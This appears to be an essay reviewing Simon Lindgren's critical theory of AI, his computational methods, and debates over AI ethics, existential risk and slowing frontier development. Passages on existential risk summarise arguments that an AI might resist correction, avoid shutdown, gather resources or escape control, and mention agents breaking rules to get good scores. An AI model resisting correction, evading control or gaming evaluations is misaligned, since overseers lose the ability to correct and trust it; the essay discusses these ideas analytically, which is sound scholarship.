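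Lindgren's idea of AI as an assemblage is broad enough to include Crawford's mines, Zuboff's data markets, McQuillan's bureaucracies and Berry's fake listeners, but this breadth makes his remedy vaguer. Zuboff can tell a legislature what to restrict because she has picked out one main cause, and McQuillan can tell caseworkers and claimants to organise. Lindgren wants the people affected by an AI system to take part in decisions about it. That is good advice for almost any system, but it doesn't help anyone choose which system to start with.

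### Data Theory

Lindgren is also unusual among critics of AI because he uses machine learning in his own research. In *Hacking Social Science for the Age of Datafication*, Lindgren (2019) objects to the idea that a large enough dataset needs no interpretation. People decide what to record, select and count, so nobody works with raw data. He is equally critical of sociologists who avoid computation. He thinks century-old theories can still explain much of what happens online, because people compete with, imitate and obey one another there as they do elsewhere.

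A year later, in *Data Theory*, he turned this argument into a method. The computer first finds patterns, and the sociologist then uses social theory to interpret them. *Yhteiskunnallisen teorian ja monimenetelmällisyyden puolustus*, Rantasila's Finnish review of the book, describes its case studies. In one, Lindgren applies actor-network theory to more than a million tweets about climate change. In another, he studies tweets about Sweden's 2018 election using Pierre Bourdieu's concept of symbolic capital, which is roughly prestige that people can use as a resource. Lindgren recommends a little theoretical anarchism, in which researchers ask how a theory can help a particular study and worry less about applying it correctly.

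This is the closest Lindgren's work comes to answering Christensen, who complained that *Critical Theory of AI* mixes Habermas with French thinkers who contradict him. The answer works when researchers use the theories only to decide what to look for, but it doesn't help when the theories conflict about what to do, as those of Habermas and the French thinkers do over whether any discussion can be free of power. According to Rantasila, Lindgren accepts that researchers need to discuss how far they can stretch a theory before it stops explaining anything.

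The book's most ambitious combination is of discourse theory and word embeddings, which Lindgren tries out on Reddit posts from 2018. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents how people use a word. Lindgren's program, word2vec, learns these numbers by predicting which words occur near each other, so words that people use in similar contexts end up with similar lists. Researchers usually compare two lists, *u* and *v*, by the cosine of the angle between them:

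cos θ = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, which researchers take to mean that the lists are unrelated.

In *Hegemony and Socialist Strategy* (1985), Laclau and Chantal Mouffe similarly argued that a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words, and that political groups fight over those relations. A "discourse" temporarily fixes meanings within some area of life. Laclau and Mouffe call a word an "element" while its meaning is still open and a "moment" once it has a position among other words. A "nodal point" is a privileged word around which the others are arranged. In Lindgren's mapping, the words in the texts are the elements, the same words with their positions in the embedding are the moments, and the words around which clusters form are the nodal points.

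The mapping works well for relations between words but badly for conflict over their meaning. As *Theoretical foundations and limits of word embeddings* (2021) explains, the technique models meaning as relational, coherent and static, whereas Laclau and Mouffe thought that meaning was never settled. If socialists use "freedom" to mean freedom from want and libertarians use it to mean freedom from taxes, word2vec blends the two uses into one list of numbers, which hides the political conflict. A researcher can recover it by training a separate model on each group's texts, but must first know who the groups are.

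Lindgren's general position has since become fairly conventional. Linköping University (2026) describes a survey of computational text analysis, according to which sociologists are moving from analysing text for its own sake to using it to advance social theory.

### What critics of AI write about

Ericson, Dobbe and Lindgren applied these methods to their own field in *Tracing Class and Capitalism in Critical AI Research*. In June 2023 they searched titles, abstracts and keywords in the Scopus index for articles that combined a term for AI with a critical one, such as "feminis\*", "marx\*" or "decolonial", or that used the phrase "critical AI studies". The search produced 1,212 results. Ericson did most of the sorting by hand, removing articles such as those that were purely technical or only used AI as a research tool. The researchers then dropped articles they couldn't download and those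 not in English, which left 300 articles with about 2.6 million words.

The researchers used doc2vec, which represents whole articles as lists of numbers, and sorted the articles into six clusters. Two are mainly about gender, one is about ethics and robotics, and one is about bias and fairness in a legal framework. The researchers combined the other two, one on labour and capital and one on surveillance, into a group of 95 articles. They included surveillance because of its link to Zuboff's work. They then compared how often certain terms appear inside and outside this group.

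| Term | Average uses per article inside the group | Average uses per article outside it |
|---|---|---|
| capital | 22.91 | 6.28 |
| Marx | 5.73 | 1.89 |
| bias | 3.14 | 14.26 |
| fairness | 1.19 | 6.01 |
| gender | 5.60 | 12.69 |

Ericson, Dobbe and Lindgren suggest that researchers who study class may avoid the word "bias" because it makes deep injustices sound like glitches. They conclude that ideas about gender and race have spread through critical research on AI, while Marxist ideas have mostly stayed in their own subfield. In a rougher search of the social sciences and humanities, 330 of 49,254 articles mentioning AI, or 0.7%, also mentioned Marx or capitalism in the title, abstract or keywords.

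The researchers would like class analysis to become part of mainstream AI research, but they warn that when critics join projects whose main purpose is to advance the technology, that purpose can crowd out the criticism. Marxists who stay out of such projects avoid this problem, but often develop concepts without testing them against evidence.

The differences in the table are less impressive than they look. Doc2vec grouped the articles by their vocabulary, and the researchers chose the two clusters because words like "capital" and "labour" stood out in them, so they were bound to find more "capital" there, as they partly acknowledge. Their count for "capital" also includes "capitalism" and "capitalist". Without those two words, the averages fall to about 6.9 inside the group and 2.6 outside. The researchers also found some authors who rely on the idea of fairness and some who attack it,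 and a word count can't distinguish between them.

The choice of search terms may also have made class analysis look more isolated than it is. The list included "marx\*" and "capitalis\*", but not "labour", "worker" or "trade union". The search could therefore miss a study of how software manages warehouse staff if the abstract didn't mention capitalism or another of the critical terms. It was much less likely to miss work by Marxist theorists. The researchers admit that their search terms shape their results, and argue that they only wanted to know how prominent each theme was, but a lopsided list of terms would distort that measure. They also excluded books, including the main works of Crawford, Zuboff and McQuillan.

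The article also contradicts itself on words beginning with "patriarch". Its text states that they are more common inside the group of 95 and offers an explanation, but its table gives 0.55 uses per article inside the group and 1.24 outside. If the table is right, these words follow the same pattern as "gender" and need no special explanation.

None of the search terms concerned AI safety or existential risk, so the study can't establish whether critical researchers neglect these subjects or write about them in articles the search didn't find.

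## The challenge to AI ethics, solutionism and safety

When Lindgren and his co-authors complain that the word "bias" makes deep injustices sound like glitches, they are applying the main argument of *Critical Theory of AI*. Written out as premises, it goes roughly like this:

1. Ownership, labour and state power shape AI, so it does not develop by a logic of its own.
2. Questions that start from the technology hide who decides about it and who gains.
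3. Work on ethics, responsibility and fairness usually starts from the technology.
4. Researchers should therefore recast these subjects as questions about power.

The publisher of Lindgren's book calls the faulty starting point an "AI first" perspective.

Few people would deny that money and governments shape AI. It is harder to show that technical questions draw attention away from other questions. An audit of hiring software draws attention away from why software is choosing staff at all only if people stop asking questions once the audit is done. This surely happens, but anyone making the argument has to show it case by case.

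Some evidence suggests that work on AI ethics usually starts from the technology. *Tracing Class and Capitalism in Critical AI Research* quotes two Handbook contributors, Caroline Bassett and Ben Roberts, who call responsible AI "primarily a technical solution to technosocial problems". Two others, Kendra Albert and Maggie Delano, find much research on AI ethics "shallow and unspecific" because it deals more with abstract harms than with effects on particular groups. But a researcher could answer that criticism by describing the effects on a particular group in detail, without mentioning capitalism.

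In his introduction to the Handbook, as Rudolph reports it, Lindgren observes that critical researchers may find "ethical AI" and "responsible AI" insufficiently critical, but that the challenge for critical theory is to improve AI ethics as well as criticise it. Ana Pop Stefanija's chapter suggests how. She wants people to ask whether AI should be involved in a decision at all before they use it, and she wants people to keep the power to reject or alter its recommendations. An auditor could add both points to an ordinary fairness check. The employer would then have to explain why it needs the software, and applicants would have some means of refusing it.

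### AI solutionism

Lindgren wrote the Handbook's chapter on AI solutionism with Virginia Dignum, a professor of computing science at Umeå and a leading scholar of responsible AI. Umeå University's *Beyond AI Solutionism*, the abstract of a talk with almost the same title as the chapter, sets out the idea. Many people treat the spread of AI as inevitable, and many also believe that AI can solve anything as long as someone handles the side effects. The speaker's examples of problems that people hand to AI range from unfair credit checks to racism and sexism.

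These two beliefs support each other. If AI is coming anyway, only its side effects are left to discuss, and AI ethics can easily become limited to dealing with them.

Suppose a bank's model turns down reliable borrowers from one part of a city. The bank can and should correct the model. But some other applicants borrow at the end of every month because their rent has risen faster than their wages. A perfectly accurate model will rate them as poor risks, and the bank will refuse them. Better credit scoring can't solve their problem, which is about housing and pay.

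Dignum's part in the chapter makes it hard to read Lindgren as an opponent of responsible AI, although it doesn't show that she shares his view of capitalism. Such cooperation seems fairly normal in Sweden. *On the importance of AI research beyond disciplines* (Dignum, Casey et al., 2023) has 20 authors, and five of Dignum's co-authors also wrote for the Handbook. The Lindgren among them is Helena, not Simon.

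Some hopes for advanced AI are solutionist in the same sense. Some people expect a superintelligence (a system far more capable than humans at almost everything) to end disease and poverty, provided that engineers first make it safe. They treat its dangers as a side effect to be fixed. The charge of solutionism doesn't apply to those who want nobody to build a superintelligence, because they don't assume that the technology should be built and then made safe.

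### From ethics to existential risk

In *Tracing Class and Capitalism*, Lindgren, Ericson and Dobbe write that generative AI brings "a whole new set of societal risks", because nobody really understands how these systems work or how they fail. Many AI safety researchers would agree, but the paper lists harms to individuals, marginalised groups, the supply of information and democratic institutions, and doesn't discuss extinction or superintelligence. Rudolph's summary of the Handbook mentions "fears of robot-led catastrophes" as one of the ways societies imagine AI. Applying Lindgren's argument to existential risk is therefore an inference from his premises, and he might not accept all of it.

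Dobbe goes further in an opinion piece of his own for AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme. He argues that talk of existential risk draws attention away from documented harms and human rights violations, and he calls a "safe frontier model" an oxymoron. Safety teams at AI companies try to make a model's output more reliable, he writes, but safety engineers learned long ago that more reliable software is not necessarily safer. A model that follows instructions perfectly can still do great damage if its operator gives it bad instructions. Dobbe concludes that frontier models are unsafe by design, which is more alarming than much of what the companies' own safety teams say.

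*Talking existential risk into being* (Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen, 2024) uses the ideas of Habermas, on whom Lindgren relies for his remedy, to examine the argument that AI surpassing human intelligence is possible, if not inevitable. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) also warns against treating such systems as an inevitable future. This is good advice, and anyone campaigning to prevent these systems has to agree that they can be avoided.

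The case for existential risk doesn't depend on inevitability. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set it out in steps:

- People find it hard to specify exactly what they want. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then couldn't eat.
- Almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep running and to gather resources, since it can't achieve the goal once someone has switched it off.
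- A system that can improve itself may become far more capable than the people who built it.
- Those people may then find that it resists correction and can outwit them.

To refute this argument, a critic has to show that one of its steps is wrong, and a study of who owns the AI industry doesn't do that.

Such a study is more useful for deciding what to do. Some sceptics say that humanity would have several chances to stop a dangerous superintelligence, and Steven Pinker's advice is simply "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues doubt that later chances, such as cutting off its resources or switching it off, would work against something that plans and persuades better than people do. If they are right, the remaining chance is to decide not to build it, but Pinker doesn't say who should make that decision. A company that refuses may lose staff and investors to one that accepts, and most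 citizens have no say in either company's choice. To make the advice work, someone has to answer Lindgren's questions about who could refuse and what they would lose by refusing.

Swoboda and colleagues object to the argument that AI is dangerous only because people are greedy or careless, and that nobody therefore needs to study how an AI system might take control. If every bad decision counts as a human failing, they reply, the claim is true of all technology and so is uninformative about AI in particular. People may also have to study takeovers to learn which failings matter. Lindgren's broad idea of an assemblage risks being uninformative in the same way, since any disaster will turn out to have social causes, even one that an engineer could have prevented.

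### Who benefits from the warnings

Critics of existential-risk arguments often point out that executives who warn of a distant catastrophe can look responsible while their products do harm now. But a warning, like any ideological statement, can serve the powerful and still be true. For example, a storm warning may be accurate even if a shipping company profits because it keeps smaller rivals in port.

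Risto Uuk, a co-author of Swoboda's article replying to these critics, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Readers should know about this affiliation, but they still have to judge the article's arguments, such as its reply to the claim that talk of extinction drives investment. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains both the alarm about extinction and the rise in funding for generative AI, which grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion.

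*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) treats critical scholars' view of AI even-handedly, as one of three competing stories. The other two come from people who fear AI could cause human extinction and from accelerationists, who want AI to develop without restraint. Like the other two groups, critical scholars gain influence when governments believe their story.

Motives matter when people have to take someone's word for something, as outsiders often must with companies' unreleased models. But guessing at the companies' motives settles little, because those motives could plausibly lead them either to play down the dangers of AI or to play them up. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy executives played down the dangers of their products. A critic can answer that an AI executive who warns of an all-powerful machine is also advertising it.

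It is easier to test whether the warnings distract people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three preregistered survey experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential threats from AI, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

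The existential headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people from immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed compared with the control group. The adjusted *p*-value is roughly the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, allowing for the many hypotheses tested.

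| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capacity to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first study, *p* < 0.01) | +0.12 (*p* = 0.22) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second study, *p* = 0.37) | +0.07 (*p* = 0.71) |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second study, *p* = 0.051) | +0.11 (*p* = 0.67) |

Only the fall in perceived impact supports the distraction hypothesis. It narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, and it didn't appear in the larger third study. Participants in that study also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

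A critic could fairly reply that people can rate every risk highly, but parliaments and research funders have limited time and money. Hoes and Gilardi also measured opinions after a single set of headlines, not after years of news. Rankings would have been a stricter test, because moving one risk up the list moves another down. They asked for rankings in the first two studies but based their conclusion on the separate ratings. Their results are therefore evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make the public care less about bias or job losses, but they provide little evidence about what governments do.

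The evidence is thinner for governments. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems while vetoing one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Joe Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job losses. These examples show that present harms can be dealt with while some people worry about extinction, but they are too few to show how much more politicians might otherwise have done. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs. A regulator who thinks biased data is the main danger will spend money on cleaning datasets, which may do nothing about a system that escapes control.

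Critics also have a reply besides the charge of distraction. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, selected from 233 search results. They found many bold claims with little support, and very little about infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They want researchers to focus less on the worst possible outcome and more on present conditions, from which any future AI must develop. A safety researcher can accept this advice, because an AI system could seize control of a power grid only if someone had connected it to the grid.

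The review is less convincing as an assessment of existential risk. Several of the papers define dangerous AI as sentient or self-aware, but the argument Swoboda and colleagues set out requires neither. Bareis and colleagues searched academic databases in September 2024 and acknowledge that books, blogs and commentaries dominate the debate. They also say that the futures under debate can be neither proved nor disproved. That is too strong, because testers such as Gray Swan already measure how often AI agents break rules to get a good score, and the results are evidence about whether developers can get systems to do what they intend.

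Their political history also contains a mistake about who believes in existential risk, which matters when analysing who benefits from the idea. They write that close ties between Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance helped bring existential risk to the centre of US policymaking. But Andreessen is an accelerationist, as they say themselves, and he has publicly dismissed such fears.

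### The dispute over slowing AI

In 2026 some of the people building AI asked for limits on their own industry. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. In November Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that included mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, and government power to block risky training. He also suggested that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture",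 meaning that an industry has bent regulation to its own advantage.

Asking who benefits is a good way to examine the charge of regulatory capture, if one asks it about each measure separately. Risk assessments and outside tests cost a rich company relatively little, so they could protect Anthropic from smaller rivals trying to reach the frontier. The waiting period most burdens whichever company has the strongest model, which could be Anthropic. Government officials whom Amodei doesn't choose would hold the power to block training, and they might use it against him. The charge fits the tests better than it fits the power to block training.

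The question applies to Sacks too. He is a venture capitalist, and investors in companies that want to build quickly stand to gain if the plan fails. The interests of the employees who signed the July letter are less clear. A slowdown might reduce the value of any shares they hold, but it might also give people with their expertise more influence.

None of this settles whether automated AI development is dangerous, whether 90 days is long enough to find a serious fault in a new model, or whether companies in other countries would wait. Amodei's plan could be necessary even if it suits Anthropic, and Sacks could be right that it favours large companies even if he has an interest in defeating it.

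But the analysis can improve the plan. Someone who worries about capture could insist that the evaluators inside the labs work for a public body and publish their findings even when the company objects. The evaluators would then be more useful to everyone else, though less useful to Anthropic as publicity. Lindgren's approach also draws attention to who is missing from the dispute over how fast the labs should build. Those arguing are company employees, a chief executive and a presidential adviser. Amodei's proposals wouldn't bring in the cleaner whose housing benefit an agency suspended.

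### The approval of everyone affected

*Algorithmic capitalism* quotes Habermas's rule from Lindgren's book, which says that valid norms must meet "(or could meet)" with the approval of everyone affected. Requiring actual approval would let one determined objector block any rule, but if possible approval is enough, somebody, often an expert or an official, has to decide what people would have said. Lindgren's phrase "practical participation" suggests that he wants the people affected to take part in decisions themselves.

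A project in New Zealand shows how this can work. In their Handbook chapter, Abeba Birhane and Zeerak Talat describe how speakers of te reo Māori, an endangered language, joined the Te Hiku project to build technology to help revive the language. According to Rudolph's summary, 2,500 people made 200,000 recordings in ten days. The project used the 310 hours of speech to build a speech-recognition model with 86% accuracy.

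That comes to about seven minutes of speech per person, and reading sentences aloud for that long isn't a discussion of norms. Companies also collect far more data from people who have approved nothing. Te Hiku is a good example because the participants shared the project's aim of keeping the language alive and were well placed to judge whether a model that was right 86% of the time would help. It is also an easy case for Habermas's rule, because most of the people affected already shared that aim.

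A billion users of a general-purpose system have no such common aim. If each spoke for one minute, the meeting would last about 1,900 years, so the organisers would have to choose representatives, perhaps by drawing lots. A panel of 1,000 would have one seat for every million users. It could hear evidence and question the company, but its approval wouldn't be the approval of everyone affected. Many of those people aren't users, including the cleaner, who never chose to use the model that scored her claim.

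Existential risk makes the difficulty worse because it affects everyone alive and people not yet born. Habermas's rule supports those who want to slow AI down in one respect, since no company has humanity's permission to risk its extinction. But a ban would also need everyone's approval, and someone with an incurable disease might refuse it in the hope that AI will lead to a cure. If both permission and prohibition fail the test, the companies carry on as before unless someone has decided in advance which should be the default, and the rule doesn't specify one.

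The remedy works better for smaller decisions. A panel of claimants could help decide whether the housing agency may suspend payments before it investigates, and the agency could give the panel a veto. A panel drawn by lot from many countries could only advise governments on the pace of AI development, but it could still ask Amodei and Sacks to justify their positions to people who work for neither of them.
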